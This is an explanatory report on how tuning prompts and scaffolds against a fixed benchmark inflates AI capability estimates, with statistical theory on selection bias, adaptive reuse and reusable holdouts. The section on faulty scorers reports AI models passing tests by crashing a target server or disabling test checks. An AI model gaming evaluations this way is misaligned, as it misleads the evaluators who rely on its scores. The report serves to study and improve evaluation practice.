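# Overfitting capability estimates by tuning prompts and scaffolds on a fixed benchmark

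## What a capability estimate is and how tuning can distort it

A capability estimate is a judgement of how well an AI system can do some kind of work. Most estimates rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score depends on the AI model, but also on the wording of its instructions, the tools it can use and the code that runs it. People who run benchmarks adjust the instructions, tools and code. If they do this using the same tasks they later report a score on, the score can rise without a matching rise on new tasks, which statisticians call overfitting.

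For the blog post *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026), AI planning researcher Tom Silver gave ten Miconic tasks to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Miconic is a standard planning problem in which a lift carries passengers to their floors. The tasks were written in PDDL, a formal language for listing the possible actions, the starting state and the goal, and the model had to return a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Silver reworded the prompt until the model solved 80% of the tasks, and also reworded it to lower the score until the model solved only 30%.

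One of the two prompts tells the model it is an AI planner, asks it to reason step by step and shows a short example of the output format. The other asks it to imagine narrating a story in which each action unfolds in turn, and to sum up the plan at the end. The storytelling prompt scored 80% and the planner prompt 30%. Silver printed both prompts and said in a footnote which got which score. A reader who sees only the prompts has no good way to guess which scored higher, let alone how many rewordings came before them.

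### What ten tasks can establish

A score on ten tasks depends heavily on luck. The usual measure of that luck is the standard error, which is roughly how far the score on a random sample of tasks tends to fall from the average over all the tasks that could have been sampled. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, it is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. Eight successes out of ten give √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) ≈ 0.126, or about 13 percentage points. The same score on a thousand tasks would have a standard error of about 1.3 points.

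The textbook 95% interval, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from 55% to 105% here, but a score can't exceed 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that this formula gives misleading intervals on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks, usually because they are too narrow. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with a hundred tasks. They recommend, among other methods, the Wilson interval, which works well on small samples. For Silver's prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94% for the storytelling version and from 11% to 60% for the planner version, so the two intervals overlap.

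Both prompts ran on the same ten tasks, so they can be compared more precisely using only the tasks where their results differ. Assuming one attempt per task, the storytelling prompt solved five more. In the most favourable case, five tasks flipped from failure to success and none flipped back. If the prompts were equally good, each flip would be a coin toss, and five tosses all land the same way one time in sixteen. Silver had also gone looking for extremes, which makes a lucky gap more likely than that. We therefore don't know how much better the storytelling prompt is on Miconic in general, or whether it is better at all. The demonstration does show that reviewers cannot tell from a prompt's text how much searching lay behind its score.

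### Models, scaffolds, variants and tasks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Much of the trouble with benchmark scores comes from confusing the phenomenon with the particular questions used to measure it.

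The model is the trained network, whose weights stay fixed throughout an evaluation. The scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let this text predictor do tasks such as repairing software. A scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench (a benchmark of tasks at a computer's command line), found that switching scaffolds around the same OpenAI model cut its accuracy by up to 29.9 points, although a larger budget per task closed the gap. Comparisons between models often don't account for this effect. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks and found that earlier work had reported results for four or more of those models under the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks.

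Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists typical techniques: prompting the model to break a problem down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Fine-tuning, which is a little further training for the task, also counts as elicitation. A variant is any combination of prompt, scaffold and settings that someone scores, so Silver's two prompts make two variants of one model.

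Tasks can have three roles: development, validation and held-out testing. Developers may read development tasks, and the model's attempts at them, as closely as they like while improving a variant. They use validation tasks only to choose among finished variants. They don't use held-out tasks to build or choose variants, so these tasks can give a fair estimate of the winning variant's performance. A variant's optimism is its score on the tasks used for tuning or selection minus its score on held-out tasks.

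The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives much the same advice in *Best Practice* (2026), on behalf of ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them. It divides the tasks slightly differently, into a handful for hands-on exploration, a tuning set for all further iteration and choice, and an evaluation set for the final score. The Network calls reporting scores on tasks already used for iteration "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation".

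### The tuning loop

The mistake is easy to make because each step is sensible. Suppose a developer has a benchmark of 100 tasks and a first draft of a scaffold.

1. The developer runs it on all 100 tasks, and it solves 52.
2. The developer reads the records of the 48 failures. In some the agent gave up early, in others it misread a tool's output, and in a few it put the answer in the wrong format.
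3. The developer edits the prompt, raises the limit on steps and adds a formatting reminder.
4. The new variant goes through the same 100 tasks and solves 58, so the edits stay. Another edit brings the score down to 55, and the developer drops it.
5. After a dozen rounds the developer reports the highest score, along with the prompt that produced it.

Tuning distorts the score here in two ways. The developer keeps the variant that scored highest, and that score is partly luck. This selection bias would occur even if the developer never looked at a task, and its size depends on the number of variants and tasks. The developer also reads the failures and so fits the edits to these 100 tasks. Some edits (perhaps the step limit) will help on any similar task, but others will help only on the tasks that prompted them. The final score combines both distortions with real improvement.

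Software can run the same loop without a person. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, had language models write Python programs to solve every task of a given planning problem. Their system runs a program on a few debugging tasks, feeds the errors back, and has the model work out the cause and revise the code. It may restart several times, and it keeps the program that does best on the debugging tasks. The reported score comes from separate evaluation tasks, which the hand-run loop above lacks. Silver says explicitly that tuning a prompt is useful, and objects only to doing it on the test set.

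### Four quantities behind one score

At its simplest, a score describes the share of a particular set of tasks that one variant got right. Even this share can change from run to run, because most models choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluation results, points out that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

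Most readers want to know how a variant would perform on tasks beyond the benchmark. The population score is the average it would get on all tasks of the kind the benchmark came from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) formalises this by treating the questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population". *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the score on the benchmark's own questions benchmark accuracy and the population score generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, and NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population. Few benchmarks are random samples. Bean and colleagues found random sampling in only 17.1% of those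 they reviewed, so the standard error is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

Benchmark scores are even less direct evidence of performance in real use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the same review used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not predict success with larger numbers. An agent can also pass a benchmark task despite behavior that would matter a great deal to a user. For example, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents on an airline-booking benchmark charged flights to the wrong credit card.

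A capability estimate can also refer to the model's ceiling, the most it could do under better elicitation. Safety evaluators particularly care about the ceiling because a malicious user may be more patient or more skilled than the evaluator. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. An evaluator cannot observe the ceiling directly and can only show that the model reaches at least some level.

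Tuning can push a score above the population score and still leave it below the ceiling, as Miconic illustrates. Suppose that Silver's storytelling prompt would solve 60% of all Miconic tasks, which is well inside the interval given earlier. The 80% on ten tasks then overstates its population score by 20 points. But the prompt has the model work out each plan in prose, which may be a poor way to use the model. Stein and colleagues instead had models write a program for the whole problem, and for Miconic they obtained one that solves every task. They used GPT-4o and three other models, not GPT-4.1, so a ceiling of 100% is plausible for Silver's model but unmeasured. An earlier attempt at the same idea, *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2023), on which Silver also worked, prints a Miconic program that failed. Treating that failure as the limit of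 the approach would have underestimated what the approach could do.

The 80% figure may therefore overestimate the share of new lift problems that GPT-4.1 would solve with the storytelling prompt, and still underestimate the most it can do on such problems. The Network's guidance warns that weak elicitation underestimates a model and that elicitation can also overfit.

### Contamination, training on the test task and faulty scorers

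Several other problems inflate benchmark scores, and people often run them together with overfitting by tuning. The remedies differ, so the distinctions matter.

Contamination usually means that the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Even without any tuning, the first score on a contaminated benchmark may be too high. The term is also used more loosely. Bean and colleagues describe how a field gradually keeps the techniques that do well on a popular benchmark, and they call this "effectively contaminating the benchmark". In this report, that is called overfitting through adaptive reuse, which means repeatedly using test tasks after earlier results on them have shaped what people try next.

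The boundary is less clear when the answers are in the scaffold rather than the weights. Kapoor and colleagues discarded their results for one airline-booking scaffold, which put worked examples in the prompt, after they discovered a data leak. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes one submission that stored encrypted solutions in the agent's program file and another that uploaded each task's test files, which its makers said was an accident. A less obvious case is a developer who reads a failed booking task and adds "check whether the customer holds a travel voucher" to the prompt, which also moves information from the test into the scaffold. A reasonable way to judge such a line is to ask whether it would help with bookings the developer has never seen. If it helps only with the booking it came from, it is a leaked answer.

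Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training, such as practice on question-and-answer formats, without the test questions themselves. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compared 56 models and found that, for equal training compute, those from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K. When they gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, both gaps shrank to about half a point. Held-out questions would not reveal this effect, because the gain carries over to every new question in the same format. The newer models' population score is higher, but that doesn't show that they know more or reason better.

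Choosing training data by benchmark score is a form of tuning in which the variants are data mixtures. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures through extensive experiments scored on benchmarks. The resulting gain is hard to interpret because part of it comes from general practice at the type of task, and part may come from luck and fit to the particular questions. Testing on fresh questions of the same type would remove only the second part.

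A faulty scorer can give credit for work the model never did. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the logs of past tests at a US government evaluation centre. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark, at least 4.8% of the logs showed a model succeeding by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On a software benchmark, some models passed by disabling the checks in the tests. Holding out tasks does not prevent this, because the same tricks work on held-out tasks that share the scorer.

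Scorers can make mistakes even when no model exploits them, and the resulting scores can be too high or too low. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that an announced correction to the grading of τ²-bench, a benchmark for AI agents, moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, and repairs raised agents' scores by up to 12 points. A developer who reads failed answers will soon notice such defects and adjust prompts to suit the scorer. Both of Silver's prompts, for example, ask for the plan between special tags so that software can extract it. Silver does not report why the failed plans failed, and some of the 50-point gap may have come from sound plans in a form that the software could not read. The score rises by the same amount whether an edit makes a sound plan readable, which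 reveals an ability the model already had, or gets a wrong plan past the checker, which is an exploit. As NIST argues, the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, so someone has to read the answers that passed and judge whether they do what the task was meant to require.

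## Theory: how much bias selection and feedback can produce

Statisticians can estimate the selection bias from keeping the highest-scoring variant if they know the number of variants, the number of tasks and how similar the variants are. Feedback, where earlier results shape later edits, is harder to analyse. Statisticians can mostly give only a worst-case error for it, which is considerably larger than the worst case without feedback.

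### The best of k equally good variants

Suppose a developer runs 50 variants once each on the same 100 tasks, and the edits make no difference, so every variant has a population score of 50%. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. Some variants will score above 50% and others below, and the developer reports the top one.

If the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve), all k of them fall below x standard errors with probability Φ(x)^k, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw does. This gives the distribution of the largest error, whose average has no simple formula but is easy to compute. The average is 1.03 standard errors for 4 variants, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50. Hu and Tang (2026) give the first two figures in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a study of AI systems that rewrite their own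 instructions. With a standard error of 5 points, the best-scoring of 50 variants should therefore score about 2.25 × 5 ≈ 11 points too high, or 61% if it actually solves half of all tasks.

A simple upper bound is the standard error times √(2 ln k). To prove this, let M be the largest of k errors, each normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let λ be any positive number.

1. e^(λM) equals one of the k terms e^(λ × error), so it can't exceed their sum.
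2. Each term averages e^(λ²σ²/2), so the average of e^(λM) is at most k × e^(λ²σ²/2).
3. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, e raised to the average of λM is no larger than the average of e^(λM).
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ, the average of M is at most (ln k)/λ + λσ²/2. The choice λ = √(2 ln k)/σ makes this smallest, and gives σ√(2 ln k).

The proof does not assume that the errors are independent. For 50 variants, the bound is 14 points, compared with the 11 just calculated. The bound is looser for small numbers of variants. With four, it gives 1.67 standard errors instead of 1.03.

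The table shows the expected overstatement in percentage points, for independent variants that all truly solve half of the tasks.

| Variants tried | 100 tasks | 400 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 8.1 | 5.1 |

Trying twenty times as many variants adds only 5 points to the bias on 100 tasks, whereas quadrupling the number of tasks halves it. Scores on very small benchmarks are especially noisy. If ten rewordings of a prompt each solve half of all tasks, and their errors are independent, the best will score 48 points higher than the worst on average when tested on ten tasks. Silver's two Miconic prompts were 50 points apart.

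In practice, variants differ in quality, which lowers the bias. Suppose their population scores vary with standard deviation s and the measurement noise has standard deviation e. In Hu and Tang's model, a share s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's lead over the average variant is real, and the rest is luck. With s and e both at 5 points, the best of 50 variants would lead the average by about 16 points, and about 8 of those points would be real. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of a chosen parent's advantage its offspring will inherit.

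Many developers test edits one at a time and keep any that raise the score, which also favors lucky results. Hu and Tang consider an edit that truly lowers performance by one standard error of the measured change. It passes the test about 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured change is on average 1.53 standard errors too high. If the standard error is 5 points, an edit that lowers performance by 5 points would appear to raise it by an average of 2.6 points when it passes.

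### Variants that succeed and fail together

Two wordings of a prompt for the same model will mostly solve the same tasks, so both scores go up if the benchmark happens to contain many easy ones. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two variants. Each error then has the form σ(√ρ × C + √(1−ρ) × E), where C is luck that all the variants share and E is the variant's own luck, each with mean zero and standard deviation one. C moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which variant wins, and it averages to zero. Selection acts only on E, so the expected overstatement is multiplied by √(1−ρ), which reduces it from 11 points to about 8 if ρ is 0.5, and to 3.6 if ρ is 0.9.

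A developer can estimate this from the results. If two equally good variants get different results on a share d of the n tasks, then σ√(1−ρ) equals √(d/2n). In Hu and Tang's experiments, rewriting an instruction changed the result on very roughly 3% to 20% of the questions. For 50 variants and 100 tasks, those shares imply an overstatement of 3 to 7 points. So the 11-point figure is too high for a developer who only rewords one prompt, and more realistic for one who compares very different scaffolds.

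### Rerun noise and task-sampling error

A score contains two kinds of luck. Rerun noise is the variation between runs of the same variant, so a fresh run on the same tasks has new noise. Task-sampling error arises when the benchmark happens to contain tasks that suit the variant. A rerun reproduces this error exactly, so detecting it requires new tasks.

Let pᵢ be the chance that the variant solves task i on any one run, and p the average of pᵢ over all tasks. The variance of a single result, p(1−p), equals the average of pᵢ(1−pᵢ) (the rerun part) plus the variance of pᵢ across tasks (the task part). If a variant solves half of all tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the rerun part is 0.09 and the task part is 0.16, for a total of 0.25. On 100 tasks, these parts give standard errors of 3 and 4 percentage points, which combine to 5 because their squares add.

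Suppose we select the highest-scoring of 50 such variants. If each has its own independent set of easy tasks, the winner's score is about 11 points too high. Rerun noise contributes 36% of that excess and task sampling 64%, in proportion to their variances. A fresh run of the winner would score about 57% on average on the same tasks and 50% on new ones. If all the variants find the same tasks easy, they share the task-sampling error, so selection can act only on rerun noise. The winner's score is then about 7 points too high, and one fresh run on the same tasks removes the whole bias. Rewordings of one prompt probably fall between these two cases.

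Rerunning the winner is a check that takes little compute, but a score that stays about the same on the rerun may still be several points too high. Averaging many runs per task has the same limit. Ten runs would cut the part of the standard error due to run-to-run variation from 3 points to about 1, but the other part would stay at 4 points.

### When selection picks something worse

If all variants are equally good, picking a lucky winner only inflates the score. But when variants differ in quality, a long search can also settle on one that is worse than a variant it has already tried. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed this in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, using classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into categories. The classifiers had three adjustable settings and only 64 examples to learn from. A search adjusted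 the settings to minimise the error under cross-validation, which trains on part of the data, tests on the rest, and then rotates the parts.

Cawley and Talbot generated the data artificially, so they could calculate each classifier's true error. Averaged over 1,000 data sets, the cross-validation error kept falling throughout the search, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. It rose because the later steps fitted the settings to peculiarities of the 64 examples.

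Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance matters at least as much in a selection score as being right on average. An error that affects every candidate equally leaves their order unchanged, but random error can put the wrong one on top. They found that the resulting loss of performance was often as large as the difference between learning algorithms. The turning point at 30 to 40 steps does not carry over to prompts, which are not numerical settings, but the mechanism still applies because it requires only a noisy score and a continued search.

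### Why feedback breaks the usual guarantee

Computer scientists study feedback through statistical queries. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) defines a statistical query as a request for the population average of a function with values between 0 and 1. A benchmark score fits this definition if the function is 1 for tasks that the variant solves and 0 for the others. The evaluator has only a sample of tasks and normally answers with the sample average.

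If the queries are fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average of n independent results differs from the true value by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). With k queries, the probability that at least one average is off by more than ε is at most 2ke^(−2nε²). For 100 variants and 1,000 tasks, the evaluator can be 95% sure that every score is within 6.4 percentage points of the population score.

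The inequality assumes that the function was chosen without knowledge of the sample. If the variant is fixed before the tasks are drawn, each task has the same chance p of being one that the variant solves. If the developer designs the variant after seeing results on those tasks, they are no longer typical for that variant, because the developer chose it to do well on them. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives an extreme example with two queries. The first is a function whose sample average encodes the entire data set in its trailing digits. The second is a function that equals 1 for every item in that data set and 0 for everything else, so its sample average is 100% and its population average is close to zero.

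Hoeffding's inequality can still give a guarantee if it is applied to every query the developer might have asked, but the guarantee is weaker. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that if all the answers so far can be recorded in b bits, they can lead to at most 2^b different next queries, so the inequality has to cover only those 2^b. A score on 1,000 tasks takes about 10 bits, so 100 scores take about 1,000 bits, and the next score is guaranteed only to within plus or minus 59 points, which is too wide to be useful. If the developer learned only whether each variant had beaten the best score so far, the total would be 100 bits and the guarantee would be plus or minus 19 points. The Ladder, a scoring rule for competitions, saves bits in a similar way by reporting only clear improvements.

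### The majority-vote attack

A guarantee can be worthless even when the actual errors are small, but *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to produce large ones. Entrants in a competition submit answers to yes-or-no questions and learn only their overall score. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the correct answers are decided by coin tosses, so no method can do better than 50% on new ones.

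If an entrant submits 100 lists of random guesses to a benchmark of 1,000 two-choice questions, each score has an expected value of 50% and a standard error of √(0.25/1000), or 1.58 percentage points. The expected maximum of 100 normal draws is 2.51 standard errors above the mean, so ordinary selection bias should raise the best list's score to about 50 + 2.51 × 1.58 ≈ 54%.

The entrant can do better by combining the lists.

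1. Reverse every answer in each list that scored below 50%. A list that got 48% now gets 52%.
2. Every list is now at or above 50%. A normal variable lies on average √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard errors from its mean, which is 1.26 points here. The lists therefore average 51.26%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the lists give. Among 100 votes, the right answer has an expected lead of 100 × (0.5126 − 0.4874) ≈ 2.5 votes. Chance moves that lead up or down with a standard deviation of √100 = 10 votes.
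4. The majority is therefore right with probability Φ(2.5/10), or about 60%.

The 101st submission, the only one that depends on earlier answers, scores about 60% on these questions and 50% on any others. The first hundred scores are well within the 6.4-point guarantee, but the last one falls outside it, even though the entrant has not read any of the questions.

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them. About 50 lists are left to vote, and the result scores about 57%. Smith gives 55% for the same ratio of submissions to questions, slightly below what a direct calculation gives. In either version the bias grows roughly with √(k/n), while the gain from picking the best of k lists grows only with √((ln k)/n). With 1,000 submissions, the reversing version scores about 79%, compared with 55% for the best single list.

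Blum and Hardt also simulated the attack using the scoring system of Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. They used 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The combined submission's public score improved rapidly as submissions accumulated, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places did not stop the attack, which works unless scores are rounded more coarsely than about 1/√n, where n is the number of public labels (1.6 percentage points here). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), a follow-up that calls the method the majority attack, found that adding random noise to the scores mostly defeats it.

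Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, applied the attack to language models. They submitted random routers, which send each question to one of two models, instead of random answers. The final router sent each question to the model chosen by a majority of the promising routers. On four benchmarks, each with several kinds of task, they compared an entrant who sees an average score only when it sets a new record with one who also sees a separate score for each kind of task. The second entrant saw those separate scores only for routers that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every kind of task.

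Averaged over the benchmarks, the attack's final router ranked first on the reused questions in 95% of trials with the separate scores, and in 49% with record averages alone. It never ranked first on the held-out questions. These attacks took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the other three. That is far more than anyone makes while tuning a prompt by hand, but an automated search could make that many.

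### How many tasks adaptive reuse needs

The same theory can also be used to estimate how many tasks an evaluator needs to answer k queries to within a fixed error α. The table omits constants and minor logarithmic factors, so it shows only how the required number of tasks grows.

| How the queries are chosen and answered | Tasks needed | Growth from 100 to 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, exact scores | (ln k)/α² | 2 times |
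| Adaptive, exact scores | k/α² | 100 times |
| Adaptive, scores with suitable noise added | √k/α² | 10 times |

The first two rows follow from Hoeffding's inequality and from attacks like the majority vote. In the third row, noise helps because it hides the contribution of any single task, so an analyst learns less about the particular sample and has less to overfit to, even though each answer is less accurate. Dwork and colleagues proved a first version of this result, and *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) improved it to the √k/α² in the table. A developer who reads exact scores from an ordinary benchmark gets none of this protection, so the second row applies.

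Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no computationally efficient method can improve on √k growth in the number of samples needed to answer k adaptive queries. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014), by Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, used this assumption to show that efficient methods can answer at most about n³ adaptive queries from n samples, which left open a requirement as low as the cube root of k. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014), by Steinke and Ullman, lowered the limit to about n² under the same assumption.

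In their proof, Steinke and Ullman construct an analyst who works out from the answers which items are in the sample, then asks a question for which that sample is unrepresentative. They use codes designed to trace pirated films to the customers who leaked them. If computing time is unlimited and the set of possible data items is limited, other methods can make the dependence on k logarithmic again. Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, proved that the known methods of this kind are essentially as good as possible, at least among methods whose answers must be accurate for both the sample and the population.

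The number of rounds also matters. Dwork and colleagues give a method for which the amount of data needed grows as r × ln k, where r is the number of times that new queries depend on earlier answers. The majority-vote attack makes 101 submissions in only two rounds, and scoring the last submission on fresh questions would expose it. By this measure, testing 50 variants as one batch is much less dangerous than testing 50 in sequence, each built on the results of the last.

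Tracking only the best score so far is easier than answering every query. Allouah and Duchi show that the requirement then grows as ln k if a benchmark has a fixed number of separate criteria. If users may weight the criteria as they like, and the number of criteria grows in proportion to ln k, the requirement returns to √k. In the worst case, a benchmark that reports many sub-scores therefore becomes unreliable after fewer queries than one that reports a single average.

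### Reading transcripts instead of scores

All these results count queries, but a developer who tunes a scaffold usually sees more than scores. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, count information instead. Let T be the variant that the developer finally chooses and φ the list of benchmark scores that all the possible variants would get. The average overstatement is then at most

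σ√(2 I(T; φ)),

where σ is the standard error of a score, and I(T; φ) is the mutual information between the choice and the scores. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing narrows down another. It is zero when they are independent, and the formula uses natural units, in which one bit is 0.69.

The proof shows that if a variant's score is too high by Δ on average when the developer chooses it, then learning of that choice must give at least Δ²/(2σ²) units of information about the scores. Averaging over all the variants that the developer might choose gives the formula. Choosing the highest of k scores gives at most ln k units, which leads back to the earlier bound of σ√(2 ln k). A choice made before seeing any scores gives no information about them and has no bias. If one variant is far better than the others, it would score highest on almost any sample, so the choice of that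 variant gives little information about the scores on this particular sample. Russo and Zou confirmed in simulations that the bias shrinks as the best candidate's true lead grows.

Information about the benchmark adds up over rounds of tuning. Suppose a developer tunes a prompt over twelve rounds, testing four edits in each and building on the best one. The final prompt is one of 4¹² possible results, so the selection can use up to 12 × ln 4 ≈ 17 nats of information. On 100 tasks, with a standard error of 5 points, the bound on the bias is 29 points. If the developer had instead written 48 variants in advance and picked the best, the bound would be 14 points.

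Now suppose that the developer looks at a variant's results on 100 tasks and then writes a new one.

- If the developer sees only the overall score, there are 101 possible values, which carry at most 4.6 units. The bound on the new variant's overstatement is 15 points.
- If the developer sees which tasks passed and which failed, that is up to 100 bits, or 69 units. The bound is then 59 points, which is more than the distance from 50% to a perfect score.
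- Full transcripts contain the tasks themselves and everything the model did, so the bound is higher still.

The theory no longer limits the bias once the developer can see which tasks failed, but the bias may still be small. The bound depends on the information that affects the final choice, and a developer may read a great deal that doesn't affect it. In an example from Russo and Zou, a researcher picks the biological marker that varies most between people and then reports its average. The choice depends entirely on the data, but for normally distributed data the average is independent of the variation, so the reported average is unbiased.

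Scaffold edits differ in the same way. If agents run out of steps on a fifth of the tasks, almost any other sample would have shown the same problem, so the decision to raise the step limit carries little information about this sample. The line about travel vouchers carries more, because a different sample might never have prompted it. Twenty such lines, each fixing one failed task out of 100, could overstate the score by up to 20 points even without luck. The bias therefore depends less on how many transcripts the developer has read than on how many of the edits would have been different with other tasks.

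### Assumptions that fail for prompt tuning

The worst-case results assume an analyst who is trying to overfit. The analyst in Steinke and Ullman's proof even knows the true distribution of the data, which would make a benchmark unnecessary. A developer normally wants edits that also help outside the benchmark, and draws on general knowledge of what helps. Allouah and Duchi state that their attacks leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. The √k and k in the table of requirements are therefore unsuitable for predicting how much hand-tuning a prompt inflates its score.

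The theory is too optimistic in another respect, because it treats the tasks as independent random draws from the population of interest. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmarks are random samples. If several software tasks come from the same project and pass or fail together, 100 tasks carry less information than 100 independent ones, and the true standard error is above 5 points. Held-out tasks from the same few projects would have the same problem.

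The value of k is also hard to determine. Developers rarely record every variant they try, and even a full record would not be enough. Dwork and colleagues note that a traditional correction for multiple testing also has to account for the analyses someone would have run if the data had been different. A developer who makes one edit after reading the failures logs one new variant, but might have made any of a hundred other edits after different failures.

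The normal approximation breaks down for variants with scores near 0% or 100%. If a variant's population score is 95%, selection can overstate it by at most 5 points, because scores can't exceed 100%. The overstatement can be much larger when the population score is near 50%, so the same tuning procedure can add little bias on an easy benchmark and much more on a harder one.

Finally, the selection formulas assume fresh tasks for each decision, but most developers reuse the same set. Hu and Tang explain why this changes the behaviour of a loop that keeps each improvement. Suppose the current prompt got a lucky 61% but truly solves 55%. A new prompt that truly solves 58% will often lose the comparison unless it shares that luck, so the loop rejects more edits, including good ones. A close rewording shares much of the luck, which makes the comparison fairer but carries the inflated score into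 the next round. Hu and Tang's model cannot predict which effect is stronger, so developers have to use held-out tasks to measure how much reusing the set inflates the score.

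## Theory: test sets designed to be reused

Held-out tasks no longer count as held out once a developer has changed a variant in response to a score on them. Computer scientists have designed ways to use one test set many times with a proven limit on overfitting. In all of them, the developer never sees the test tasks and submits variants to an algorithm that reveals less than the exact scores. Some algorithms add noise to the scores, and others keep most scores secret.

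### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, needs a training set, which the analyst may study freely, and a holdout set, which only the algorithm can read. In prompt tuning, these would be the development tasks and the validation tasks. The evaluator sets a threshold, an amount of noise, and a budget for how many times the algorithm may reveal a holdout score. For each variant the developer submits, the algorithm works as follows.

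1. Compute the variant's score on both sets.
2. Add random noise to the threshold, and check whether the two scores differ by more than this noisy threshold.
3. If they don't, return the training score.
4. If they do, return the holdout score with some fresh noise added, and take one from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points, and a variant solves 62% of the development tasks and 60% of the validation tasks. The algorithm will probably return 62%, which the developer already knew, so the only new information is that the two sets roughly agree. Suppose the developer then adds hints for particular development tasks, which raises the development score to 75% but the validation score only to 61%. The gap is now 14 points, so the developer gets a noisy figure near 61% and loses one unit of budget. Edits that work equally well on both sets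 use almost none of the budget. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of queries the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size n of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted queries grows no faster than about n².

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 20,000 artificial records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. There was nothing to learn, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new records. They split the records evenly into a training set and a holdout set. Their analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, and combined the 500 with the strongest correlations into a classifier. Its accuracy appeared to be over 63% on both sets. When the analyst used the holdout set only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points, the reported accuracy was off by no more than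 about 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout. Dwork and colleagues set the threshold and noise lower than their proof requires, so the results show that the method can work with settings the proof doesn't cover.

### Why privacy limits overfitting

Thresholdout's guarantee comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a group without revealing any one person's data. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one item in its data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is small, the output reveals very little about any single item.

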